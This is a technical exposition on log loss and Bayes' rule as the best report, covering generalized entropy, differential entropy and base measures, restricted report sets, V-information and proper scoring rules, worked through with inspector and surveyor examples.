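For example, suppose three curves remain possible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first and third peak at 30 degrees and the second at 40. The engineer should report 0.7 for 30 degrees and 0.3 for 40, with an expected loss of 0.881 bits. The entropy of the posterior over the curves is 1.485 bits. The other 0.604 bits are uncertainty about which of the two curves that peak at 30 degrees is right, which does not affect the answer to the firm's question. If the engineer instead reported the most probable curve's peak as certain, the expected loss would be infinite.

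### Is the argument circular?

Neither proof relies on $p$ coming from Bayes' rule. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* uses this to let the belief be the output of any learning method, including deep learning and non-Bayesian ensembles. The best report is then the distribution the method produced.

Suppose a colleague misapplies Bayes' rule and arrives at 0.9 after the "faulty" reading. Under his own belief, the expected loss is 0.469 bits if he reports 0.9 and 0.522 bits if he reports 0.8, so he prefers 0.9. Under the inspector's belief of 0.8, reporting 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.786 bits. By the theorem, each of them reports optimally given their own belief, although only the inspector has updated correctly.

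The identity is therefore circular as an argument for Bayes' rule, because the expectation already uses the posterior. It shows which belief the inspector should report, but not how to form it. The circularity doesn't affect the claim about entropy, which holds for any belief, however it was formed.

### Choosing a rule before the data arrive

A better argument for the posterior starts before the test. At that point the inspector can choose a *rule* that assigns a report $q_d$ to each possible reading $d$. To compare rules he needs only the *joint distribution* $p(x,d)=p(d\mid x)\,p(x)$, the probability that the part is in state $x$ and the reading is $d$. The average log loss of a rule is

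$$\sum_d\sum_x p(x,d)\,[-\log q_d(x)].$$

With even prior odds and a test that is right 80% of the time, the joint probability is 0.4 for each of the two correct combinations and 0.1 for each of the two mistakes. Let $r$ be the fault probability he reports after a "faulty" reading and $s$ the one he reports after a "sound" reading. The average loss is

$$-0.4\log r-0.1\log(1-r)-0.1\log s-0.4\log(1-s).$$

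He can choose $r$ and $s$ separately. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives $0.4/r=0.1/(1-r)$, and so

$$r=\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.1}=0.8.$$

This is the fraction in Bayes' rule, including its denominator, though the minimization did not use a posterior. The same calculation gives $s=0.2$.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, prove the general result, which earlier authors had also found. A rule minimizes the average loss exactly when it returns the conditional distribution of the outcome given the data, except perhaps for data that have probability zero. Their theorem covers every loss under which stating one's own belief is the only best report, so it gives no reason to prefer the logarithm. The proof averages first over the outcomes for each reading and then over the readings. For log loss and finitely many possibilities,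 this turns the average loss into

$$\sum_d p(d)\,\Big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid d)\big)+D\big(p(\cdot\mid d)\,\big\|\,q_d\big)\Big].$$

No rule can change the entropies, and each divergence is zero only when $q_d$ is the conditional distribution.

We can use this argument to distinguish good ways of updating from bad ones. In the better factory, where one part in ten is faulty, using the test but neglecting the base rate is considerably worse than ignoring the test. Someone who neglects the base rate reports a 0.8 probability of a fault after a "faulty" reading and 0.2 after a "sound" one, for an average loss of 0.722 bits. Someone who ignores the test and always reports 0.1 has an average loss of 0.469 bits. The conditional distribution gives about 0.31 after a "faulty" reading and 0.03 after a "sound" one, and its average loss is 0.364 bits.

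The averages can come from records instead of beliefs. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how to estimate conditional distributions by minimizing the average loss over a sample. If 260 of 1,000 parts tested "faulty" and 80 of those turned out to be faulty, the report with the least average log loss for that reading is $80/260\approx0.31$. The inspector can find it without knowing the prior or the accuracy of the test. Frequencies in real records will only be close to the underlying probabilities, but the argument is no longer circular, because the weights come from parts that someone has taken apart.

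### Does the plan still apply afterwards?

One could accept all this and still ask why the inspector should stick to his plan after seeing the reading. In a comment on Zellner's *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem* (1988), the statistician Bruce Hill asked whether a Bayesian may reformulate models and priors after seeing the data, and answered with "a clear 'yes'". He considered this freedom essential to any sensible approach.

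Hill's view is plausible when the data contain a surprise. Suppose the inspector planned to report 0.8 after a "faulty" reading, gets one, and notices that the needle on the gauge is bent. In principle, the bent needle is part of the data and the joint distribution should have covered it, but nobody can list every such possibility in advance. The argument from before the data is therefore strongest when nothing happens that the decision-maker hadn't considered.

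Another argument does not need a plan. After the reading, the inspector crosses out the combinations it rules out and keeps the old joint probabilities of the rest, 0.4 for a faulty part and 0.1 for a sound one, without rescaling them. He then chooses $r$ to minimize $-0.4\log r-0.1\log(1-r)$ and again gets 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* shows that, in general, conditioning minimizes expected disutility under the original belief, counting only the possibilities compatible with the evidence. The proof assumes that the evidence had a positive probability and that each belief has lower expected disutility than any other when the expectation is calculated from that belief.

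*Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends this approach with three premises. The first is that accuracy is the only fundamental source of epistemic value for a belief. The second is that, under every legitimate measure of accuracy, each probabilistic belief has the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated from that belief. The third is that a person should maximize the part of expected utility that comes from possibilities the evidence hasn't ruled out. The author had proposed the argument with Hannes Leitgeb and later changed his mind about it, but now accepts it again.

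The last premise is the weak point, because a critic of Bayes' rule will ask why the surviving possibilities should keep their old relative weights, and keeping them is most of what the rule requires. This problem doesn't arise before the test, when the joint probabilities are what the inspector believes. So a defender of conditioning has to explain either why a plan that was good before the data arrived should still be followed afterwards, or why the old weights still apply.

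### Bayes' rule from other minimizations

Several authors obtain the posterior by minimizing something that no outcome ever determines. Zellner treats updating as a way of processing information. The inputs are the prior and the *likelihood*, meaning $p(d\mid x)$ as a function of $x$ for the data that actually arrived. The outputs are a new distribution $q$ and the overall probability of the data, $p(d)$, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. He measures the information in each by an average logarithm and minimizes output minus input:

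$$\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)+\log p(d)-\sum_x q(x)\big[\log p(d\mid x)+\log p(x)\big].$$

The minimum is zero, and only the posterior attains it. Zellner therefore describes Bayes' rule as 100% efficient, meaning that it neither loses information nor adds any. He proves the result with Lagrange's method, but Kullback pointed out in a comment that the proof could be shorter, because the whole expression equals $D(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid d))$, which is zero only when $q$ is the posterior.

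The order of the two distributions in the divergence matters. Under log loss the weights come from the posterior, whereas in Zellner's criterion they come from the candidate $q$. If the inspector declares a part certainly faulty, his expected log loss is infinite because there is a 20% chance that the part is sound. Zellner's criterion is only 0.322 bits, because $q$ assigns that possibility zero probability and so it gets no weight.

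Bernardo objected that he could not see what the log-likelihood was supposed to be information about. He offered the reporting problem as an alternative, with a utility of $A\log q(x)+B(x)$. For positive $A$, this gives the same best report as log loss because the report cannot affect $B(x)$. Zellner answered that this was "a fundamentally different result", since his own involved no utilities and no assumption that people should maximize expected utility. He was right about the difference, but his criterion relies on giving the log prior and the log-likelihood equal weight, and he noted that other weights lead to a rule other than Bayes'.

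Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, want to update beliefs even when no one has a trustworthy probability model for the data. They replace the likelihood with a loss $\ell(x,d)$ that connects the unknown quantity to the data, such as the distance between a proposed median and an observation. The updated belief minimizes

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x,d)+D(q\,\|\,p),$$

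where $p$ is now the prior. The first term rewards agreement with the data and the second penalizes departure from the prior. The solution is proportional to $p(x)\,e^{-\ell(x,d)}$. When the loss is $-\ln p(d\mid x)$, this is Bayes' rule.

Bissiri and colleagues justify the choice of penalty separately, by requiring that updating on two pieces of data in turn give the same belief as updating on both at once. They prove that, within a broad family of divergences, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence meets this requirement. But it does so at any scale, so the relative weight of the data remains open. If the inspector doubles the data loss, a "faulty" reading multiplies his odds by 16 instead of 4 and raises his probability of a fault from 0.5 to about 0.94. If he halves the loss, the probability rises to about 0.67. Both weightings treat successive readings consistently, so consistency alone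 does not yield Bayes' rule.

In *Coherent Information Deletion*, Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026) adapt the construction to remove data from a belief. They reverse the sign of the data loss and penalize departure from the current belief. If the inspector deletes the "faulty" reading with the same weight he used to add it, his odds are divided by 4 and his probability returns from 0.8 to 0.5.

Hill and Dall'Aglio (2012), in *Bayesian Posteriors Without Bayes' Theorem* (a different Hill), minimize a worst case instead of an average. They rescale the likelihood so that it sums to one and treat it as a second distribution, $\ell^*(x)$. The information in an event is minus the logarithm of its probability. For each event they add the information under the prior to that under $\ell^*$ and subtract the information under the candidate $q$, and they look for the $q$ whose largest shortfall is as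 small as possible. For finitely many outcomes, the largest shortfall always occurs at a single outcome and equals

$$\max_x\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)\,\ell^*(x)}.$$

Raising $q$ at one outcome means lowering it at another, so the expected loss is least when the ratio of the prior times the likelihood to $q$ is the same at every outcome. The $q$ that meets this condition is the posterior.

Here are the four criteria for an inspector who starts at even odds and sees a "faulty" reading, in bits:

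| Quantity to minimize | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.8$ | $q=0.9$ | $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected log loss of a report | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.786 | infinite |
| Output minus input information | 0.322 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.322 |
| Expected data loss plus divergence from the prior | 1.322 | 1.000 | 1.053 | 1.322 |
| Largest shortfall of information | 2.322 | 1.000 | 1.170 | 1.322 |

All four rows are smallest at 0.8. The second and third differ by exactly 1 bit, which is $-\log_2 p(d)$, so Zellner's criterion and that of Bissiri and colleagues rank the candidates identically when the data loss is the negative log-likelihood. Certainty is as good as even odds in those two rows, better in the fourth, and the worst possible choice under log loss.

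The lower three criteria build the posterior from the prior and the likelihood, so they avoid the objection that the expectation already contains the answer. But each gives the two equal weight from the start. The argument made before seeing the data requires no choice of weights, because the prior times the likelihood is the joint probability of the outcome and the data.

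## Continuous quantities and restricted sets of reports

Both proofs assumed that there are finitely many outcomes and that the posterior itself can be reported. Both assumptions can fail when a surveyor reports the depth of a buried pipe, because depth varies continuously and the report form may have room only for a mean and a standard deviation.

### Reporting a density

Under a smooth belief, every exact depth has probability zero, so the surveyor reports a density $q$ instead, with a loss of $-\ln q(x)$. A density is expressed per unit of some quantity, such as per metre of length. Grünwald and Dawid make that quantity part of the decision problem by fixing a *base measure* $\mu$, which assigns a size to each set of outcomes. The size is usually length on a line and the number of outcomes in a finite set, where a density is an ordinary probability. A report can be any nonnegative function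 whose integral with respect to $\mu$ is 1.

If the belief has a density $p$, the expected loss splits as before:

$$-\int p\ln q\,d\mu=\underbrace{-\int p\ln p\,d\mu}_{h_\mu(p)}+\underbrace{\int p\ln\frac{p}{q}\,d\mu}_{D(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

Jensen's inequality again shows that the divergence is never negative. So if $h_\mu(p)$ is finite, $p$ is a best report and $h_\mu(p)$ is the least expected loss. When the base measure is length, $h_\mu(p)$ is the *differential entropy*. The best report is unique only as a distribution, because changing the density at a single point doesn't change any probability or the expected loss.

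### Negative entropies and changes of unit

A normal belief with standard deviation $\sigma$ has differential entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. If the surveyor's posterior for the depth is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the entropy is −0.88 nats. In centimetres the standard deviation is 10 and the entropy is 3.72 nats, although the surveyor knows as much as before.

Both facts come from the loss. Near the middle of the posterior the density is about 4 per metre, and $-\ln 4$ is about −1.39, so a report that concentrates its probability close to the truth has a negative loss. The same density is about 0.04 per centimetre, which gives a loss of about 3.22. Changing from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100, so every loss, and therefore the least expected loss, rises by $\ln 100\approx4.61$ nats.

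The zero is therefore arbitrary and, as Shannon notes, corresponds to a uniform distribution over one unit. An entropy of −0.88 nats means that the surveyor expects a lower log loss than someone who knows only that the pipe lies within a given one-metre range. The exponential of the entropy is a width, and it is the same in either unit, $e^{-0.88}\approx0.41$ metres or $e^{3.72}\approx41$ centimetres. Shannon interprets this width using a long series of $n$ independent quantities with the same density. The smallest region that holds, say, 99% of the probability has a volume whose $n$th root approaches the width as $n$ grows.

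Rounding also removes the ambiguity. If the surveyor reports the depth to the nearest millimetre, the outcomes are discrete again, and each has a probability of roughly its density times one millimetre. The Shannon entropy is then about 6.02 nats, whichever unit the surveyor used for the density. This entropy increases without limit as the rounding gets finer.

### Losses that depend only on the outcome

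Switching to centimetres adds the same amount to every loss. A more general change adds a term $k(x)$ that depends on the outcome but not on the action. This leaves the Bayes actions unchanged, and the entropy becomes

$$H_L(p)+\sum_x p(x)\,k(x).$$

The added term is linear in the belief. Grünwald and Dawid show that changing the base measure has exactly this effect on log loss, provided the old and new measures assign size zero to the same sets.

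Because the term can differ between beliefs, it can change which of them counts as more uncertain. Suppose one person thinks the side of a square plot is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 12 metres, and another thinks anything from 20 to 21.5 metres is equally likely. If they report densities for the side, the first person's belief has the higher entropy, 0.69 nats against 0.41. If they report densities for the area, the loss rises by $\ln(2x)$ for a side of $x$ metres, since a small change in a long side changes the area more than the same change in a short side. The entropies become 3.78 and 4.13 nats, so the second person is now more uncertain. Both answers are correct, so a claim that one continuous belief is more uncertain than another needs a base measure.

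Average reductions in entropy do not have this problem, because the added term cancels. Its expected value is $\sum_x p(x)k(x)$ before an observation and $\sum_x p(x\mid d)k(x)$ afterwards. Averaged over the possible data, the second equals the first, because the posteriors average to the prior. Shannon relies on this cancellation when he defines the capacity of a continuous channel as a difference of two entropies, which does not depend on the coordinates even though each entropy does.

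The accountant who charged 6 euros for every part that did not bring in its price provides a discrete example. In his books, a "faulty" reading raises the inspector's entropy from 5.00 to 6.00 euros, and a "sound" reading lowers it to 2.00. The average after the test is 4.00, so the test saves 1 euro on average. The saving is the same in the original books, where the entropy falls from 2.00 to an average of 1.00.

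### Point masses

The belief about the gauge that may be stuck at exactly 0 has no density with respect to length, which is why its entropy was minus infinity. This can be solved with a different base measure, which assigns size 1 to the point 0 in addition to the length of the range from 0 to 1. A spike of height 1,000 at 0 would now have a total probability of 1,000, so it can no longer be reported. The belief has a density of one half both at 0 and across the rest of the range, and its entropy is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats, which is the uncertainty about whether the gauge is stuck. However, someone has to choose the size of the point, and a size of 0.01 instead of 1 gives an entropy of −1.61 nats.

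The finite case involves a similar choice. Shannon entropy counts each outcome once. If the inspector counts "faulty" twice, because a faulty part can be cracked or warped, the density of "faulty" is half its probability. At a fault probability of 0.8, the entropy rises from 0.722 to 1.522 bits, which is the entropy of a belief over three outcomes (cracked, warped and not faulty) with cracks and warps equally likely.

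### Probability as the base measure

The base measure can itself be a probability distribution. Grünwald and Dawid show that the entropy of a belief is then minus its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution, even for beliefs without a density, where the entropy and minus the divergence are both minus infinity. This entropy is never positive, because anyone can report a density of 1 everywhere, which restates the base measure and has zero loss for every outcome. It is zero only when the belief equals the base measure. Changing units has no effect, since the density is now a ratio of two probabilities.

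The prior is a natural choice of base measure. Suppose the surveyor's prior for the depth is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and an instrument reduces this to 0.1 metres whatever it reads. The differential entropy then always falls by $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats. With the prior as base measure, the entropy starts at zero. It falls to −0.32 nats if the reading leaves the mean unchanged and to −0.82 nats if the mean moves by 0.2 metres, although the two posteriors are equally wide. Averaged over all readings, it falls by 0.69 nats, the same as the differential entropy.

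This choice also repairs a gap in Neiswanger and colleagues' statement of the identity. They integrate over all the functions that might describe the unknown relationship. When those functions form an infinite-dimensional space, there is no equivalent of length to integrate against, so the integral needs another base measure. The prior works if each measurement of the function contains normally distributed noise, as in their set-up, because the posterior then has a density relative to the prior. Their results about the location or height of a peak do not need this repair, since those quantities are ordinary numbers.

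### When the form does not offer the posterior

Neiswanger and colleagues assume explicitly that the set of reports contains the posterior. If the form only accepts reports from some smaller set $Q$, the same split of the expected loss gives

$$\inf_{q\in Q}L(p,q)=H(p)+\inf_{q\in Q}D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The decision-maker should choose the permitted report with the least divergence from the posterior, if there is one. The least expected loss is the Shannon entropy plus that divergence.

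Suppose the inspector's form accepts only fault probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. His expected losses, in bits, are:

| Report | Belief 0.7 | Belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.371 | 2.688 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.9 | 1.103 | 0.786 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.881 | 0.722 |
| Least divergence | 0.119 | 0.064 |

At a belief of 0.8 he should report 0.9. A belief of 0.7 is halfway between 0.5 and 0.9, but he should report 0.5, because overstating the probability by 0.2 here gives a higher expected loss than understating it by 0.2. The best report changes from 0.5 to 0.9 at a belief of about 0.73.

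The resulting generalized entropy has three straight pieces, as it does in any problem with three useful actions. It is flat at 1 bit between beliefs of about 0.27 and 0.73, so evidence that moves the inspector from 0.5 to 0.7 does not reduce his expected loss. It also stays above zero at certainty. An inspector who knows that the part is faulty still loses 0.152 bits, because he cannot report certainty on the form.

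### Only normal distributions

Now suppose the surveyor may report any normal density, with mean $m$ and variance $v$. If the belief has mean $\bar x$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi v)+\frac{\sigma^2+(\bar x-m)^2}{2v}.$$

The expected loss is least at $m=\bar x$ and $v=\sigma^2$, where it equals $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. This holds whatever the shape of the belief, so the entropy depends only on the belief's variance. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, prove a more general version for exponential families, which are sets of distributions whose log densities are linear in a fixed list of statistics. When reports are restricted to such a family, the least expected loss is the largest Shannon entropy of any distribution that gives those statistics the same averages as the belief does.

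If the form also fixes the variance $v$, the surveyor can only choose the mean $m$. The log loss is then $(x-m)^2/(2v)$ plus a constant, and its entropy is the variance of the belief, $\sigma^2$, divided by $2v$, plus the same constant. With $v=\tfrac12$, as in Xu and colleagues, the entropy is $\sigma^2+\tfrac12\ln\pi$. Since the entropy of squared error is $\sigma^2$, log loss and squared error have the same entropy, up to scale and a constant, when the surveyor can report a location but not a degree of certainty.

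The table compares the three forms, in nats. A Cauchy distribution has a bell-shaped density with such heavy tails that its variance is infinite.

| Belief | Any density | Any normal | Normal with variance ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | −0.88 | −0.88 | 0.58 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Gauge with an even chance of being stuck at 0 | minus infinity | 0.29 | 0.68 |
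| Cauchy, scale 1 | 2.53 | infinite | infinite |

The values in each row rise or stay level from left to right because each form accepts fewer reports than the one before. Allowing only normal reports gives the gauge a finite entropy, since a normal density wide enough to cover the whole range can't also have a spike at 0. But the best normal report, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.32, gives no information about whether the gauge is stuck. For the Cauchy belief, the same restriction raises the entropy from a finite value to infinity, because every normal report has an infinite expected loss.

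Xu and colleagues treat absolute error in the same way, using densities proportional to $e^{-|x-m|}$. The resulting entropy is the average distance from the median, plus a constant, because the median is the best $m$. They mistakenly give the mean. If a part is coded 1 when faulty and 0 when sound, and is faulty with probability 0.8, the average distance is 0.2 from the median and 0.32 from the mean.

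### The inspector's decision as a choice of report

Even the choice between scrapping and shipping a part can be treated as log loss with a restricted set of reports. Suppose the inspector may report a fault probability of either 0.9976 or 0.0183. If the part is faulty, the low report has a log loss about 4 nats larger than the high one, just as shipping loses 4 euros more than scrapping. If the part is sound, the high report has a log loss about 6 nats larger, just as scrapping loses 6 euros more than shipping. The losses in the two problems therefore differ only by a term that depends on the outcome and not on the inspector's choice, so he should make the high report exactly when he should scrap the part, at fault probabilities above 0.6.

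This does not work for every decision. Under the waste levy, for example, shipping was cheaper in both states, but no report can have a lower log loss than another for every outcome. It would have to give every outcome a higher probability than the other report does, which is impossible because both sets of probabilities sum to one.

### Minimizing the divergence the other way round

Variational inference, a family of methods for approximating posteriors that are too hard to compute, also selects the closest member of a convenient set. But it usually minimizes $D(q\,\|\,p)$, whereas minimizing expected log loss is equivalent to minimizing $D(p\,\|\,q)$. The order of the arguments matters most when the set contains nothing close to the posterior.

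Suppose the surveyor knows that the pipe runs about one metre to the left or right of a path, with even odds and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres on either side. Under log loss, the best normal report has its mean on the path and a standard deviation of about one metre, which gives an expected loss of 1.42 nats. It puts most of its probability where the pipe almost certainly isn't, but it covers both possible locations.

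Minimizing $D(q\,\|\,p)$ instead gives a narrow normal density on one side, with a divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$ of about 0.69 nats, compared with 18 for the wide density. But reporting the narrow density would give an expected log loss of about 99 nats, because the pipe has an even chance of being on the other side.

The reversed order is used because it is easier to compute. $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is an average under $q$, which the user has chosen to be easy to work with, whereas $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is an average under the posterior, which the user could not compute. The resulting approximation may be good enough for many purposes, but it is generally not the best permitted report under log loss.

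### Reports that a limited predictor can produce

In these examples a form limited the reports. Xu and colleagues consider a predictor whose limits are its own, such as a shortage of computing time. They describe it by a *predictive family* $\mathcal V$, a set of rules. Each rule $f$ assigns a report $f[d]$ to every possible input $d$ and a report $f[\varnothing]$ to the absence of input. The *predictive $\mathcal V$-entropy* is the least expected log loss within the family, first without and then with the input:

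$$H_{\mathcal V}(X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f[\varnothing](x)],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid D)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E[-\log f[d](x)].$$

The first minus the second is the *$\mathcal V$-information*. If the family contains every rule, the first is the Shannon entropy, the second is the average Shannon entropy of the posterior, and the $\mathcal V$-information is the average reduction in entropy. If the rules report normal densities of variance ½ whose mean is a linear function of the input plus a constant, the $\mathcal V$-information is the reduction in mean squared error from linear regression, which equals the outcome's variance times $R^2$.

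A family must satisfy one condition, called *optional ignorance*, which requires that any report a rule can produce also be available whatever the input. Without this condition, an input could raise the expected loss. Suppose a clerk may report 0.5 when he has no test reading but must report 0.99 or 0.01 when he has one. If the test is right 80% of the time, having the reading raises his average loss from 1 bit to 1.34 bits.

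The $\mathcal V$-entropy without input is a generalized entropy in DeGroot's sense, with a restricted action set. The version with input departs further from the earlier setting, because a limited rule may tie the reports for different inputs together, whereas the inspector could choose his report for each reading separately.

For example, suppose an instrument has two lamps. The first lights at random. The second matches it if the part is sound and differs from it if the part is faulty. Neither lamp alone gives any information about the part, but together they show whether it is faulty. Suppose a predictor starts from some odds and multiplies them by one fixed factor if the first lamp is lit and by another if the second is lit. If sound and faulty parts are equally likely, its best report is always 0.5, with a loss of 1 bit. If it also has an input that records whether the lamps differ,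 larger factors can bring its loss as close to zero as desired.

In Shannon's theory, by contrast, no calculation on the data can increase the information they carry about the outcome. This result is called the *data processing inequality*. Xu and colleagues give encrypted messages as their main example of the difference. A reader with unlimited computation could break the code, so a ciphertext carries as much Shannon information as the plain text, but a realistic reader can use hardly any of it until someone decrypts it. Restricting the list of reports would not produce this effect if the predictor could still assign them freely to inputs. The rule for assigning reports could then include any processing of the raw data.

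$\mathcal V$-information also depends on the direction of prediction, whereas Shannon information is the same both ways. Cryptographers assume that some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. If $y$ is such a function of $x$, a limited predictor can get from $x$ to $y$ but not back.

### Estimates from data

Restricting the family makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of an estimate from $N$ samples, on the assumption that every log density lies between $-B$ and $B$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the error is at most

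$$4\,\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathfrak R_N$ measures how well the family can fit pure noise in a sample of that size. The bound is rather loose. With $B=5$ and 10,000 samples, the second term alone is 0.24 nats at 90% confidence. For a family flexible enough to approximate every rule, the first term may be too large for the bound to be useful.

Their experiments suggest that a simple family of predictors can be useful even when it is wrong. On simulated gene data with 20 genes and 660 data points, a family of cubic polynomials was better than four standard estimators of Shannon information at identifying which genes regulate which. In another experiment, they recovered the order of 20 shuffled video frames. When the motion was deterministic, every pair of frames had the same Shannon information, so it couldn't be used to find the order. The restricted predictor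 could still recover the order for frames fewer than nine steps apart.

A third experiment shows the danger of relying on one family. Some methods try to remove a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from data by making the attribute unpredictable to a chosen adversary. On three datasets, these methods worked against the kind of adversary used in training but often failed against other kinds.

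### Measuring how hard a dataset is

In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) define the difficulty of a dataset for a model as a lack of $\mathcal V$-information. They estimate this information by training the model twice, once with the inputs and once with blanks in their place, and comparing the log losses on held-out examples. They also score each example by taking the log probability that the first model gives the correct label and subtracting the log probability that the second model gives it.

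The score can be negative. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, "Cynthia chewed." is labelled "ungrammatical" and scores −3.51 bits, which means that seeing the sentence reduced the label's probability by a factor of about 11. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring examples had the wrong label, so the score is a practical way to find errors. Scores from different models had correlations above 0.80 on a large set of sentence pairs but only 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar data, so a low score may reflect the model as much as the example.

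*Data Checklist* (2024) tests datasets for flaws with a conditional version of the measure, the information an input adds beyond some other attribute. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) compares models' internal representations by how much information about one a limited predictor can recover from another. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) presents the framework's main strength as a common scale, in bits, for many kinds of comparison.

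The $\mathcal V$-information depends on the variance chosen for the family. For the surveyor's instrument, which cuts the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 metres, the Shannon information is 0.69 nats. If the family contains only normal densities with a standard deviation of 0.1 and means linear in the reading, the $\mathcal V$-information is 1.5 nats. If their variance is ½ instead, it is 0.03 nats. A restricted predictor can therefore gain more from an input than an unrestricted one, because its expected loss without the input is higher. This cannot happen if the family includes the best report for someone with no input, as a flexible classifier's family normally does.

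### What the best rule in a family leaves out

$\mathcal V$-information depends only on what the best rule in a predictive family could achieve, and a system may not use that rule. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems with the same predictive family and the same input. The input carries one bit of $\mathcal V$-information for both, but one system makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time.

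*From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) separates this kind of failure from two others. The message may lack the information, the receiver's family may be unable to use it, or the receiver may have learned a poor rule. The second failure produces a *family gap*, which equals an average divergence when the receiver sees only a summary of the message. Suppose an instrument tests a part twice, with independent errors, but shows only a warning light, which comes on if either reading is "faulty". With even prior odds, the average loss is 0.540 bits for someone who sees both readings and 0.668 bits for someone who sees only the light. The gap of 0.128 bits is the average divergence between the two observers' posteriors. Better training could not remove it, but a display that showed both readings would.

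Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that $\mathcal V$-entropy limits only the time a predictor needs to make a prediction. Finding the best rule may take far more computation than anyone has. They also object that it measures only what remains unpredictable, and not how much structure the predictor had to learn. Their alternative considers programs $P$ that run within a time limit and chooses the one that minimizes

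$$|P|+\mathbb E[-\log_2P(x)],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The expected log loss of the chosen program is the *time-bounded entropy*, and its length is the *epiplexity*.

The time limit matters, for example, when a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. A million-bit string generated from a 256-bit seed has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a secure generator and an observer limited to polynomial time, the string's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to a constant. The string is therefore almost all noise to this observer, who can learn almost nothing from it.

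The sum of the two quantities is the generalized entropy of a decision problem in which the action is to choose a program and the loss is the program's length plus its log loss. The length depends on the action, so it can change which program is best, whereas a term that depends only on the outcome cannot. Neither quantity alone is the least expected loss of this problem. A small change in the belief can make a different program optimal, and epiplexity may then jump while the sum changes smoothly.

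## Proper scoring rules

Log loss is not the only loss that makes the posterior the best report. A *scoring rule* assigns a loss $S(x,q)$ to the report $q$ when the outcome is $x$. If $S(p,q)$ is the expected loss of that report under the belief $p$, the rule is *proper* when

$$S(p,p)\le S(p,q)\quad\text{for all }p\text{ and }q,$$

and *strictly proper* when the two sides are equal only for $q=p$. Under a proper rule a person's own belief is a Bayes action, and under a strictly proper rule it is the only one. Someone whose belief is the posterior should therefore report the posterior under every strictly proper rule. The value of the least expected loss does depend on the rule, and only log loss makes it the Shannon entropy.

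Waghmare and Ziegel credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and the computer scientist John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. Some authors treat scores as rewards to maximize, which reverses every sign.

For two outcomes, Brier's rule is the earlier squared-error problem, in which the inspector guessed a number for a part coded 1 if faulty and 0 if sound. His guess is now the probability of a fault that he reports, and his expected loss is again smallest only when he reports the probability he believes.

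### Rules that favour a false report

A simpler idea is to pay the inspector the probability he gave to the state he actually finds. The loss is then $1-q(x)$. If he believes that a part is faulty with probability 0.8 and reports $q$, he expects to lose

$$0.8(1-q)+0.2q=0.8-0.6q.$$

This falls as $q$ rises to 1, so he should report that the part is certainly faulty. The table compares this linear rule with two strictly proper rules for a belief of 0.8.

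| Reported probability of a fault | Linear | Squared error | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.722 |
| 0.9 | 0.260 | 0.170 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | infinite |

The linear rule also fails for densities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, consider someone whose belief is a standard normal distribution and whose reward is the reported density at the outcome. An honest report has an expected reward of 0.28. Reporting a uniform density between −0.5 and 0.5 raises this to 0.38, although the person thinks the outcome will probably fall outside that range.

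A bad rule can also mislead whoever judges the forecasts. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) compares five invented forecasters, including a pessimist who has the same information as the best forecaster but misuses it. Log loss ranked the best forecaster first, while the linear rule ranked the pessimist first.

Small changes to a proper rule can make it improper. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) studies a family of rules that replace the square in squared error with another power. If the inspector's belief is 0.8, he should report 0.8 only when the power is 2. He should report 0.667 if the loss is the cube of the distance between report and outcome, and 0.941 if the power is 1.5.

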